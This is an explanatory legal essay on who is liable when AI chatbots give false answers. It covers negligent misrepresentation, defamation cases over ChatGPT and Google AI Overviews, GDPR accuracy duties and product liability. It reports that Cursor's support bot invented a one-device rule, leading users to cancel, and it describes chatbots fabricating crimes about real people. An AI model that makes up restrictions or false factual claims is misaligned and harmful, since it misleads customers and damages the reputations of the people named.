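
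In April 2025, users of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. A support bot using a human first name told one of them by email that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. No such policy existed. Other users read about the reply online, and some cancelled their subscriptions before the company corrected the mistake and apologised.

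The bot's statements would be easy to attribute to Cursor, since it was answering the company's support mail. But few customers would have had much to claim. One who bought a second subscription at $20 a month and kept it for six months would have lost $120. The made-up rule would not have bound existing customers, because a company generally cannot add a restriction to a contract just by saying it is already there. Cursor probably lost much more, in cancelled subscriptions and goodwill, than any customer did.

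A chatbot that is merely offensive may cause no legal loss. In January 2024 a customer of the delivery firm DPD, who was trying to find a missing parcel, got the firm's chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how useless the company was. DPD switched off the AI part of the system. The customer had asked for the swearing, believed nothing false, and spent no money because of the replies, so he could not have proved negligent misrepresentation. Unprovoked abuse is more serious, because a racist reply could breach discrimination law and an insult that states a falsehood about a named person could be defamatory.

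A business may also have to deal with a regulator even when no customer has lost anything. In October 2025 the Dutch data protection and consumer authorities called on companies to keep their chatbots from giving incorrect, evasive or misleading information, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP and ACM* (2025). They also want customers to always be able to reach a person. ICTRecht's *Responsible use of AI chatbot for customer service* reports that both authorities had heard of chatbots that gave wrong return policies or rude answers.

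### When the policy and the assistant disagree

The flood customer could argue that the assistant's answer changed her policy. If it did, the insurer would owe her the full $40,000 for repairs, because contract law aims to put her where she would have been if the promise were true. But she already had the policy when she asked her question in March, so the answer could not have been part of what she originally paid for. At common law, a promise of extra cover for no extra premium is also usually not binding, because she gave nothing in return. *State Farm* does not help her much, because the computer in that case had renewed a policy, whereas the assistant only described one.

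A claim for negligent misrepresentation is more promising. Damages are meant to put her where she would have been without the false statement, so she could claim the $39,500. The main dispute would be over the policy wording. She could cite *Moffatt* to argue that customers need not check one of a company's statements against another. The insurer would answer that Air Canada never produced its contract, whereas the insurer can produce the policy she had at home, which explicitly excludes floods.

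The insurer could use the wording in two ways. If a court decides that relying on the assistant was unreasonable, her claim fails. If it decides that her reliance was reasonable but that she was partly at fault for not checking, contributory negligence only reduces her damages. A finding that she was 25% responsible would leave her with $29,625. The taskforce accepts that contributory negligence can apply to harm from AI, but a court is less likely to find it against a consumer than against a business, according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026).

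She also has to prove what the assistant wrote, as Moffatt did with a screenshot. If she has no screenshot and the insurer deleted its logs, an English court could draw inferences in her favour or view her evidence more generously, according to the summary of the taskforce's statement in A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. So deleting logs is not a safe way for a business to avoid claims.

### What English law would count as careless

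The taskforce generally thinks existing English law can handle harm from AI, with judges extending it case by case. In negligence, it expects the duty of care to fall most often on those closest to the AI's use. A radiologist owes the patient the same duty whether or not she uses AI to read a scan. The AI tool's developer may also owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool probably made errors that could cause harm and that radiologists would find hard to spot.

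False statements also raise the question of who made them. The taskforce thinks that a developer is unlikely to be "making a statement" to a chatbot's users, and that courts will look at the company that put the chatbot in front of them. The answer then depends on whether the company presented the chatbot as speaking with its authority. Enyo Law notes that no English court has yet decided whether an AI system can make a statement on a person's behalf, so the taskforce's view is a prediction.

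A company can weaken the case for treating a chatbot's answer as its own by making clear that a machine wrote it and that nobody has checked it. Slaughter and May report that someone who passes on output identified as AI-generated, with no knowledge or belief about its content, probably is not responsible for its accuracy. That may protect a website that offers a general chatbot for entertainment, but the argument is much weaker for an insurer that invites customers to ask its assistant about their cover. A&O Shearman add that even with a disclaimer, a company may be making implied claims about how it developed or tested the tool. Wong similarly says that a person who gives detailed legal or medical advice for a fee cannot expect a general disclaimer to remove her duty entirely.

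The taskforce is most specific about professionals such as doctors and lawyers. According to A&O Shearman, it thinks a professional is likely to breach her duty if she does not properly check that an AI system suits the task, or does not oversee its output. She should also understand the system well enough to use it for other people. In some cases she could be negligent for not using AI. Enyo Law gives the example of an auditor with too many similar transactions for people to realistically review one by one.

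A court might apply similar expectations to an insurer's assistant, but oversight would have to take a different form in live chat. The insurer could test the assistant on flood questions before launch, read a sample of conversations every week, and send questions about exclusions to a person. The customer would have a good argument that the insurer was careless if it did none of this, but she might lose if it did all of it and one bad answer still got through.

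Some organisations can be liable even when they have been careful. An English hospital has a non-delegable duty to keep its patients safe, so it remains responsible even when it gives the work to someone else. The taskforce's example is an NHS trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust could be liable even if it took every reasonable step. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the taskforce added this point after consulting on a draft. Such duties are rare, and an insurer answering questions about a policy probably does not have one.

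Deceit is a separate tort and much harder to prove. It requires someone who knew that a statement was false, or did not care whether it was true, and who intended others to act on it. A language model cannot meet this requirement, so the claimant has to show that a person did. That person need not have read the particular answer. If the insurer's managers learned that the assistant was wrongly telling customers they had flood cover, and left it running because it reduced calls, they might have been reckless enough to be liable for deceit.

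### California's ban on blaming the machine

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI did so autonomously. The bill added this rule to the state's code as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), cited cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm as a reason for the law. But the law's wording covers any kind of harm, so it also applies to harm from a chatbot's bad advice.

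A claimant still has to prove her case under ordinary rules, including California's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, because the law does not create strict liability. The section expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If the flood customer sued in California, the insurer could not defend itself by saying that the model made up her cover on its own, but it could still argue that she would never have bought the other policy, or that the integrator or the provider was partly to blame.

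Foreseeability is the most awkward of these. The law allows evidence of it, but bans an argument very close to "Nobody could have predicted that the model would write this". The two rules are compatible if the question is whether the insurer could have foreseen this kind of error, rather than the exact sentence. Any company that uses a language model to answer insurance questions in 2026 can foresee that it will sometimes misstate a policy. The defence would work better for a truly strange error, such as telling a customer to drain her boiler after a year of correct answers about insurance. The taskforce draws a similar line in English law. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes its exception for autonomous acts, which applies only if "acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable".

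### Can a company be careless about a model it cannot inspect?

Deployers can reasonably object to being held responsible for a model's mistakes, much as a restaurant might object to being held responsible for how its oven was wired. The insurer did not train the model, cannot see how it works, and may not know when the provider changes it.

The usual reply is that the insurer decided how to use the model and chose its documents and safeguards, none of which required access to the model's internals. Similarly, employers don't need to know what their employees are thinking to train them, check their work and keep beginners away from difficult cases. In CBA National, Kirsten Thompson of the law firm Dentons compares the likely dispute to one between an employer and a staffing agency, in which the employer blames the agency for sending a bad temp and the agency blames the employer's training.

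Testing from the outside has limits, though. Suppose the insurer asks its assistant 500 realistic flood questions and every answer is correct. The true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, because a system with that rate would pass such a test about one time in twenty. At that rate, 20,000 flood questions a year from customers would produce about 120 wrong answers. A change to the model after the test could raise that number without anyone at the insurer knowing.

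The objection is therefore strongest when the insurer has tested thoroughly and the search has found the right page, but the model's answer has misstated it. The words are still the insurer's, but a court might well find that the insurer took reasonable care. The customer would then have no negligence claim against the insurer and would bear the $39,500 herself, unless she could make the provider pay.

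## When a provider answers for false statements about people and companies

The flood customer has no contract with the provider, and her loss is purely economic, so her claim against the provider would probably fail. The builder whom the assistant falsely described as bankrupt has no contract with the provider either, but he can sue for defamation, the tort of communicating a false and damaging statement about someone to a third person. Defamation lets him claim for work he lost because his reputation suffered.

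The best-known lawsuits of this kind concern OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. Both companies offer these products directly to the public, so the provider is also the deployer.

### Who speaks when nobody wrote the sentence

The elements of defamation vary between American states. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a Delaware Superior Court ruling, Adams (2026) lists five for that state. The statement must be defamatory, reach a third party and refer to the claimant. The third party must understand that it is damaging, and the claimant must suffer an injury. Tennessee, whose law Google wanted the court to apply, also requires proof that the publisher was at least negligent about the truth.

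The builder would first have to show that the assistant made a false statement of fact. Courts consider how a reasonable reader would understand the words, not what the speaker meant, so it makes no difference here that a language model has no intentions. The statement must also be about him. It is no defence that the assistant mixed him up with a bankrupt firm of almost the same name, because readers will think the statement is about him.

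Defamation requires publication, which means that the statement reached someone other than the claimant. A builder who asks a chatbot about himself and is the only person to read the false answer has no claim. Courts can presume that somebody read a statement in a newspaper, because the newspaper prints the same text for everybody. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so the builder has to find another person who received the false one.

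Fault is the hardest element to apply to a machine. In the United States, a private person generally has to prove at least negligence, while a public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. It does not require spite. When the defendant is an organisation, Adams explains, the claimant must show that state of mind in the people responsible for the publication. Nobody at a provider reads a chatbot's answer before the user does, so the claimant has to show that employees already knew either that the model makes mistakes in general or that it was making this mistake about this person.

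Finally, the claimant must show harm, which the builder can do by pointing to cancelled jobs. Some accusations, such as that someone committed a serious crime, are defamation per se, so the claimant need not prove a specific financial loss. In England, a claimant doesn't have to prove fault but must show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. For a company, that means serious financial loss.

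### The journalist who did not believe ChatGPT

Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI in 2023 over an answer ChatGPT gave to one journalist, Frederick Riehl. Riehl was researching a lawsuit in which the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, accused Washington State's attorney general of harassing it. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, Riehl first pasted parts of the foundation's complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then gave it a link to the document. ChatGPT replied that it could not read documents on the internet, but after he tried several more times, it produced a summary anyway. This time, ChatGPT described the lawsuit as accusing Walters of embezzlement and identified him as the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer.

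Riehl already had the real complaint and a press release about it, and he sat on the foundation's board. Within about an hour and a half, he knew the accusation was invented.

On May 19, 2025, a Georgia court granted OpenAI summary judgment, a ruling without a trial because the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. The court held, first, that the answer had no defamatory meaning under Georgia law, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken it to describe actual facts. Such a reader would have seen ChatGPT's repeated disclaimers, known from experience that it could produce fiction, and just learned that it could not open the link. Riehl himself had not believed the answer.

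The court also found no fault on OpenAI's part. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters offered no expert to contradict him. Walters argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would sometimes make things up. The court replied that this would be strict liability, because a developer would be liable for every mistaken output however much care it took. The court also classed Walters as a public figure on gun rights, so he needed to prove actual malice, which he could not do having failed to prove negligence.

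Finally, Walters conceded under oath that the answer had not damaged him and that he wanted no compensation for actual loss, which rebutted any presumption of harm. Georgia law also ruled out punitive damages (money awarded as a punishment) because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

Other claimants can avoid most of these problems. Suppose ChatGPT falsely tells a homeowner that her builder is bankrupt. Unlike Riehl, she has no documents to check the answer against, so she believes it and hires someone else. The builder has lost a job, but he would still have to prove negligence, which would probably mean paying for an expert of his own. Goldman, a law professor, called the lawsuit terrible but sees a problem with the standard the court applied. He points out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that OpenAI is large enough to set the industry's standard in practice,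 so it will probably always meet that standard, while smaller providers may not.

### The Munich judgment

A German court took a very different view of the reader. In January 2026, Google's search box suggested adding *Betrugsmasche* ("scam") to searches for Verlagshaus24, the online shop of a Munich publishing house. Accepting the suggestion produced an AI Overview. One version began, in a translation by the trade news site PPC Land, "Yes, there are indications of scams and dubious practices". The overviews connected the publishing house and a subsidiary with firms accused of luring people into unwanted subscriptions, and advised readers what to do. The first source listed was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers.

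The publishers' lawyers complained on February 2. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and pointed to an online form, so they complained again there. A search on February 10 still produced much the same text. On February 24 Google asked for more information. Later overviews omitted the accusations and included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious firm.

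On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court I ordered Google to stop making most of these statements (LG München I, 2026). The judgment depends on the distinction between a direct interferer, who infringes someone's rights by their own conduct, and an indirect interferer, who contributes to an infringement by somebody else. German courts had treated search engines as indirect interferers. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice held that a search engine has to act only after a specific notice of an infringement that is obvious at first glance. It reasoned that nobody could use the internet without search engines, and that a search engine cannot investigate what the pages it lists say because it has no contact with the people who wrote them.

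Google asked for the same treatment. The Munich court refused, mainly because the overviews were newly worded text rather than lists of other people's pages. They answered the query with "Yes", arranged the material under headings that appeared in none of the sources, and recommended what to do. Google had introduced the system, and only Google could influence its algorithms. Above all, the overviews connected the publishers with the dubious firms and accused the publishers of frequently changing names, although none of the linked pages did either.

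In the court's view, neither reason for protecting search engines applied to overviews. People can navigate the internet with links alone, so an overview is useful but not essential. Google could also check an overview without contacting anyone, by comparing it with the pages it was supposed to summarise. Software that makes this comparison already exists, and it would probably have caught the worst errors here, because the law firm's article did not contain the publishers' names.

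The court was also unwilling to leave the publishers without a remedy, which would have happened if Google had won. They could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the accusations. If Google had to remove only obvious infringements, it would not have to remove this one, which became apparent only after a close look.

At the hearing, Google argued that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges answered with a rule from press law that a publisher is liable for a false headline that is complete in itself, even if the article inside corrects it, because some people read only the front page. An overview is also complete in itself. The court added that if everyone had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it. A Canadian tribunal had rejected a similar argument in *Moffatt*, but the customer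 in that case had a contract with the company whose chatbot misled him.

### An order to stop, with no finding of fault

This judgment is only an interim injunction, a temporary order that holds until the courts have examined the dispute fully. The publishers had to meet a lower standard of proof than in a full trial. Google owes them no damages, but if it breaks the order, a court can fine it up to €250,000 for each breach, payable to the state.

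This kind of injunction does not require fault, so the court had to find only that Google was responsible for an unlawful statement and might repeat it. To get damages, the publishers would have to bring another claim and prove at least negligence, which Walters failed to do. The Munich order to stop repeating a false statement therefore conflicts less than it seems to with the Georgia court's refusal to award damages to a man who had suffered no loss.

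The burden of proof also differed. German law required Google to show that the accusations were true, because most of them damaged the publishers' reputation. Google produced complaints from review sites, but the court found that these concerned poor service, not customers tricked into subscriptions. American claimants in cases like Walters's have to prove that the statement was false.

Google did win on two points. The court let it keep connecting the publishers with a debt collection agency, because that claim was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google and the publishers had not disproved it. The court also refused to ban a sentence about selling subscriptions dishonestly, which appeared in neither overview and which readers might at most have inferred.

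The order raises a practical difficulty. Google pointed out that the overviews had changed, but the court held that nobody could safely rule out the old accusations coming back, which is fair because the system writes a new answer each time. A newspaper can obey such an order by not reprinting an article, whereas Google has to prevent a model from making the same claim again in different words.

The court left open the possibility that a provider must check an overview only after a complaint. It did not need to decide, since the publishers had complained twice, but it refused to limit the duty to obvious infringements. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) suggests that this duty to investigate complaints may matter more to search companies than whether the overviews count as their own words. The law firm is also sceptical of the court's main argument, because search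 engines have always ranked and arranged information automatically, and it is not obvious that doing so in full sentences should make an operator an author. If it does, operators may suppress accurate but critical summaries to be safe.

This argument has some merit, but it applies mainly to overviews that faithfully repeat what a source says, which the Munich overviews did not do. A Berlin court ruled on a case closer to faithful repetition on June 1, 2026, after a perfume company objected to AI texts that named its brands alongside cheaper imitations. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that the court did not regard this as Google's own use of the trademarks, because the texts largely reflected the ordinary search results, each statement had a supporting link, and users knew that Google did not sell perfume. The Munich and Berlin rulings also concerned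 different laws, so they can both be right.

Other German courts have come closer to the Munich view. According to PPC Land, a Frankfurt court accepted in September 2025 that a false overview could make Google liable, but dismissed the case because the overview at issue was not false. Vetrugno adds a Hamburg ruling on a chatbot's fabrication and the Hamm judgment about the doctors with invented specialist titles, and sees the courts converging (*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*).

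Google announced on June 12, 2026 that it would appeal the German ruling, as Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling* (2026) reports. Google said the case was about "specific and narrow errors", not the way AI Overviews work in general. The Decoder expects the company to cite the Berlin decision (*Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*).

### American claims after Walters

Robert Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. He had already brought and dropped a similar suit against Meta, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). His complaint lists 22 answers that he says Google's AI products gave between August 14 and October 17, 2025. These included claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had taken part in the Capitol riot of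 January 6, 2021, and that he had shot a man in the leg. Starbuck says that all of this, including the sources, is invented. Google does not contend that the statements are true.

On July 24, 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the case, without deciding whether Google had defamed the claimant. At this stage, a Delaware court assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true and asks whether he could possibly win. Google had also agreed, for this motion only, to assume that AI output can be defamatory.

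Google argued that Starbuck had not identified anyone who received the answers. He alleged that two people had asked him about such claims in person, and that Google's AI had generated a figure of 2,843,917 users who received falsehoods about him. Google objected that this figure came from a system that, by his own account, constantly made things up. Adams thought it at least possible that the system tracked its users and that the number was right.

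That may be correct procedurally, but the number is very weak evidence. A chatbot doesn't normally have access to records of what it told other people, and an exact figure is the kind of detail a language model can invent. Google's logs would be much better evidence, and Starbuck can now ask for them. The same caution applies to his allegation that the AI confessed to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams accepted this too as a possibility to investigate.

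Starbuck has a better argument based on what he told Google. He complained publicly on X in December 2023 and February 2024, and corresponded with an employee. His lawyers then wrote to Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 answers. Walters told OpenAI nothing before he sued, and could show only that the company knew its model made mistakes. If Starbuck's letters named the false claims and reached people who could stop the model from repeating them, a jury might find that Google knew. Adams had not seen the letters, so whether they did both remains to be proved.

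The second pending case is similar. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that in May 2025 Google's overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women, and cited Wikipedia for part of this. He says the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. The error probably arose because Keene's work for the FBI was to befriend a suspected serial killer in prison, and a summary of pages about both men could easily attribute one man's sentence to the other.

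In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Chicago let part of Keene's case continue. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that the judge treated Keene as a limited public figure, so he too must prove actual malice. Keene filed an amended complaint on October 14, alleging that he first complained to Google on May 27, 2025, that the company privately apologised for an "unknown error", and that false statements continued until late September 2026.

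Some of the newer statements will be harder for Keene to win on. One overview described him as a "former drug-dealing kingpin" and another mentioned a ten-year sentence for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy. He says he was never a kingpin, never sold guns, and was never charged with a weapons crime. But he did go to prison for drug offences, and American courts generally ignore inaccuracies if the substance of a statement is true. That rule clearly would not protect the statement about a life sentence for three murders.

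Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, may have the simplest claim. It alleges that Google's overview falsely said the state's attorney general was suing it over deceptive sales practices, and that customers cancelled contracts as a result. If a court treats Wolf River as a private party, the company needs to prove only negligence, and cancelled contracts are the kind of harm that Walters lacked. The case has moved slowly, partly because of a dispute over which court should hear it. Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed a deadline, and a federal judge sent it back to state court, according to a notice in Reason's *Large Libel Models*.

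### Section 230

A defence in American law could end such lawsuits before anyone argues about fault. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. If a customer writes on a review site that the builder is bankrupt, the builder can sue the customer but not the site.

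The argument against protecting generated text relies on the words "another" and "in part". OpenAI's model composed the claim that Walters had embezzled money, which no other person had made, and the statute's definition of a content provider includes a company responsible for only part of the creation. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that a flat-sharing website had helped to develop unlawful content by requiring users to complete questionnaires, and so lost its protection for their answers. A model that writes the whole statement contributes far more to it than the website contributed to those answers.

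Defenders of protection argue that a model works entirely from other people's text and responds to a user's prompt. Courts have protected automated summaries before. In 2016 another appeals court ruled for Google over a search extract that showed a man's name beside words about indecency with a child. Those words came from a different case on the same page. Google's software had cut and joined the text but had not written any of it.

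Under these arguments, whether Section 230 applies may depend on the output. If a website falsely reports that the builder is bankrupt and an overview repeats this accurately, the falsehood comes from another content provider and Section 230 may well apply. If the website correctly reports that a different firm is bankrupt and the overview names the builder instead, the falsehood first appears in the overview and is much harder to call somebody else's information. The Munich court stressed a similar difference, though it had no such statute to apply.

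Neither *Walters* nor *Starbuck* settles whether Section 230 protects generated content. The Georgia court decided *Walters* on meaning, fault and harm, and Google's three arguments in *Starbuck*, in Delaware, concerned damages, publication and actual malice. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that generated content goes beyond what Section 230 protects. His remark has no legal force, and the Court decided that case without interpreting Section 230.

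The EU's Digital Services Act gives hosts equivalent protection. A hosting service such as a forum is not liable for what its users post unless it knows that a post is illegal and fails to act promptly. Google could not use this defence in Munich because the court had already decided that the overviews were Google's own content.

### Data protection and the duty to be accurate

People in the EU may have another remedy, even if nobody else has read the false statement. In 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who was not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. None of this had happened, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. In March 2025 noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, complained on his behalf to the Norwegian data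 protection authority.

The complaint relies on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway. Article 5 requires personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person, to be accurate. Whoever decides how to use the data must take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors without delay. Holmen can complain under the GDPR even if the system generated the answer for him alone, whereas to sue for defamation he would have to find somebody else who had received it.

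Correcting the error is difficult. A bank can fix a customer's wrong birthday by changing one entry, but a language model has no entry for Holmen, only numerical settings that make some sentences about him more probable than others. OpenAI can add a filter to block a particular answer, and ChatGPT stopped describing him as a murderer after it began to search the web. But noyb argues that the false information may still be inside the model, and asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to remove the error.

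OpenAI's main defence in such disputes is that its model predicts likely words and that users should not treat them as facts. The UK's data protection regulator takes an intermediate position, in which the accuracy required depends on what people use the system for. A story generator can invent things about a named person more freely than a tool people use to look that person up. On that view, a provider cannot offer a product as a source of information and then describe its answers as fiction. The Munich judges took a similar view of the usefulness of overviews.

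The Munich publishers could not use the GDPR, because it protects only human beings. The builder could use it if he worked in his own name, but a building company could not.

### What the warnings achieved

Disclaimers came up in all of these disputes, with very different results.

| Dispute | Warning or chance to check | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters* | Repeated warnings, and a reply that the link would not open | Helped OpenAI on both meaning and fault |
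| Munich | Links to sources and an information box behind a menu icon | No defence |
| *Starbuck* | Google says that users saw a warning | Left until there is evidence |
| *Keene* | Google cites the words "may include mistakes" | Disputed whether it appeared |
| Holmen | ChatGPT's general notice about mistakes | noyb argues that it does not satisfy the duty |

In *Walters*, the warnings made it less reasonable for Riehl to believe the answer, and they also showed that OpenAI had taken some care. The first effect depends on the reader. Google relied on it in Keene's case too. Mealey's (2026) reports in *Google* that the company told the judge in January that ordinary users would not believe its overviews conveyed facts. Goldman observes that if such notices are enough to defeat a defamation claim, there is no point in bringing more of these cases.

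The argument relies too heavily on a general notice. The notice appears beside true and false answers alike, so it doesn't help readers decide which to doubt. Someone who looks up a builder will probably either ignore it or stop using the product. Riehl disbelieved ChatGPT mainly because he had the real complaint. A neighbour who copies the accusation into a group chat may also leave the notice out.

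A provider has a stronger defense if its warning is specific. If the assistant had written "I found a bankruptcy notice for a firm with a similar name, but cannot tell whether it is the same one", a reasonable reader would not conclude that the builder was bankrupt. The statement would also be true. Adams declined to rule on Google's warnings until it was clear what they said and who saw them, which seems the right approach.

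### When a deployer shows the text under its own name

The builder's claim differs from all of these cases because the accusation appeared in the insurer's assistant. He would most naturally sue the insurer, which showed the accusation to a customer. A warning would help the insurer less than it helped OpenAI, because a person who asks her insurer to recommend a builder expects it to know something about local builders.

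Vetrugno thinks the Munich court's reasoning covers any company that places a generative system between itself and the public. That is probably right for the insurer, which introduced the assistant and offers it to customers. But the court also relied on Google's control over the algorithms, and the insurer controls only its instructions, documents and filters, while the provider controls the model. A German court would have to decide whether both companies are direct interferers or the provider merely contributes to the insurer's statement.

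The provider could also argue that it published nothing to the customer, since it sent the text only to the insurer's software. That argument is fairly weak, because the provider sells the model so that businesses can show its output to people, and common-law courts can hold an original speaker responsible when someone foreseeably repeats a statement. Fault would be harder to prove than publication. The provider may never have heard of the builder, and evidence that it had worked to reduce hallucinations could help its defense, as similar evidence helped OpenAI.

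He can change that by writing to both companies, with a screenshot and proof that he is solvent. In the United States, a provider that ignores a specific complaint can no longer say it knew only about errors in general. In Germany, the complaint makes the question that the Munich court left open irrelevant. Google's request for more information three weeks after the first complaint did not help it in Munich, so the insurer needs somebody to receive such letters and a way to stop the assistant from repeating the claim.

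Section 230 could complicate the builder's case further because it protects users of an online service as well as providers. The insurer might argue that the sentence came from "another information content provider", the company that made the model. The builder would reply that the insurer's instructions and documents had helped create the sentence. The provider could argue that the information came from the insurer's documents and the customer's question. If a court accepted both the insurer's and the provider's defences, the builder would have nobody to sue.

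## Whether a wrong answer is a defective product

An insurer might defeat the flood customer's negligence claim by showing that it had tested its assistant thoroughly. That evidence would help it much less under product liability, which holds manufacturers strictly liable for injuries from defective products.

Courts developed product liability law for things such as cars and water heaters, and have mostly refused to apply it to information, such as the advice in a book. A language model is hard to classify because it is software, which can malfunction, but it produces text, which does harm only when somebody acts on it.

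### Three kinds of defect

American law generally distinguishes manufacturing, design and warning defects. A product has a manufacturing defect when it differs from what its maker intended. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* mentions Richard Welge, who cut his hand when a peanut jar shattered as he pushed the lid back on. Jars of that design do not normally shatter when closed. A product has a design defect when every unit is dangerous in the same way and a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, as with a ladder whose rungs are all too far apart. A product has a warning defect when its instructions or warnings are missing or inadequate, as when a drug label omits a dangerous interaction.

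One false answer among hundreds of good ones resembles the bad peanut jar only a little, because the same model produced all of them while working as its developer built it, by sampling from probabilities. Some false answers come with that design, so a claimant would do better to challenge the design. She could argue, for instance, that the developer should have trained the model to abstain more often. The large differences in how often leading models guess suggest that this is possible. The provider would reply that a more cautious model also leaves more people without help. The two sides would then be arguing about what a reasonable developer would have done, which is close to arguing about negligence. Strict liability would therefore help her much less than it would help someone harmed by the bad jar.

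In a failure-to-warn claim, the customer would argue that the assistant should have told her it had not checked her policy's exclusions. To give such warnings, the assistant would have to recognise when they are needed.

### Mushrooms, charts and horseradish

In 1991, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, decided *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*. Two mushroom enthusiasts had relied on a reference book to decide which wild mushrooms to eat, and both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, alleging that the book was wrong about how to identify the deadliest species. The publisher had bought finished copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited the book.

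The judges said that the book's paper and print may be a product, but its ideas are not. They feared that strict liability would deter people from writing about anything that might lead to an injury, which they thought would be worse than less innovation in tyres or power tools. The negligence claim failed too, because a publisher has no duty to investigate whether its books are accurate. The publisher also had no duty to print a warning, since it would have had to check the whole book to know what to warn about. That last argument does not apply well to the provider of a language model, which tests its own product for errors before release and publishes some of the results.

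The claimants' best point was a comparison with aeronautical charts, which several American courts had treated as products. One chart had omitted the highest ground near a landing site. Another had correct figures, but two of its drawings appeared to share a scale when one covered five times the distance of the other. The Ninth Circuit replied that a chart is a technical tool like a compass, whereas the mushroom guide was like a book on how to use a compass. A compass can be defective because it injures its user directly or because it misdirects them into danger. The court added that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be comparable to a compass.

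A phone app that labels a photographed mushroom "edible" is quite close to a compass, because it has one technical job and the user sees only the result. A chatbot discussing the history of mushroom picking is closer to the book, and most business assistants are somewhere in between. The chart with two scales is an awkward precedent for providers because its fault was misleading presentation. Model output that presents a guess in the same tone as a fact has a similar fault, even if each word can be defended as information.

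The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, also excluded advice from product liability. On December 31, 2016, an Austrian newspaper printed a herbal column that recommended applying grated horseradish for rheumatic pain. The column said to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, according to reuschlaw's *Advocate General at the ECJ*. A reader followed the instructions and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held in *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) that the article did not make the newspaper a defective product. The judges treated health advice as a service and looked for a defect in the inherent characteristics of the newspaper itself, as 2TG's *Is advice in a newspaper a product?* (2021) explains.

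Free expression is a weaker reason for this result than for the mushroom ruling, because nobody was defending the idea that horseradish should stay on for five hours. The mistake happened in production and was about as close to a manufacturing defect as a text can get, but the court still excluded it from product liability.

### Chatbots as products in American courts

The leading American ruling on chatbots is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Character Technologies runs an app in which people talk to fictional characters. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 following months of such conversations. The company argued that product liability law does not apply to a service or to intangible content and ideas, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026).

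On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, refused to dismiss most of the lawsuit. She accepted that courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products. But Garcia also complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave its characters human mannerisms, and did not let users exclude indecent content. Conway held that the app was a product for claims arising from design defects like these, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that a language model's output is speech protected by the First Amendment.

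Google remained in the case as the alleged maker of a component. Under Florida law, a component maker can be liable if the component was defective, or if the maker played a substantial role in integrating it into a product and that integration made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had supplied the underlying technology and computing services tailored to the app. A provider that sells an insurer access to a standard model has a much smaller role in integration, so a claimant would probably have to show that the model itself was defective. Garcia and the two companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

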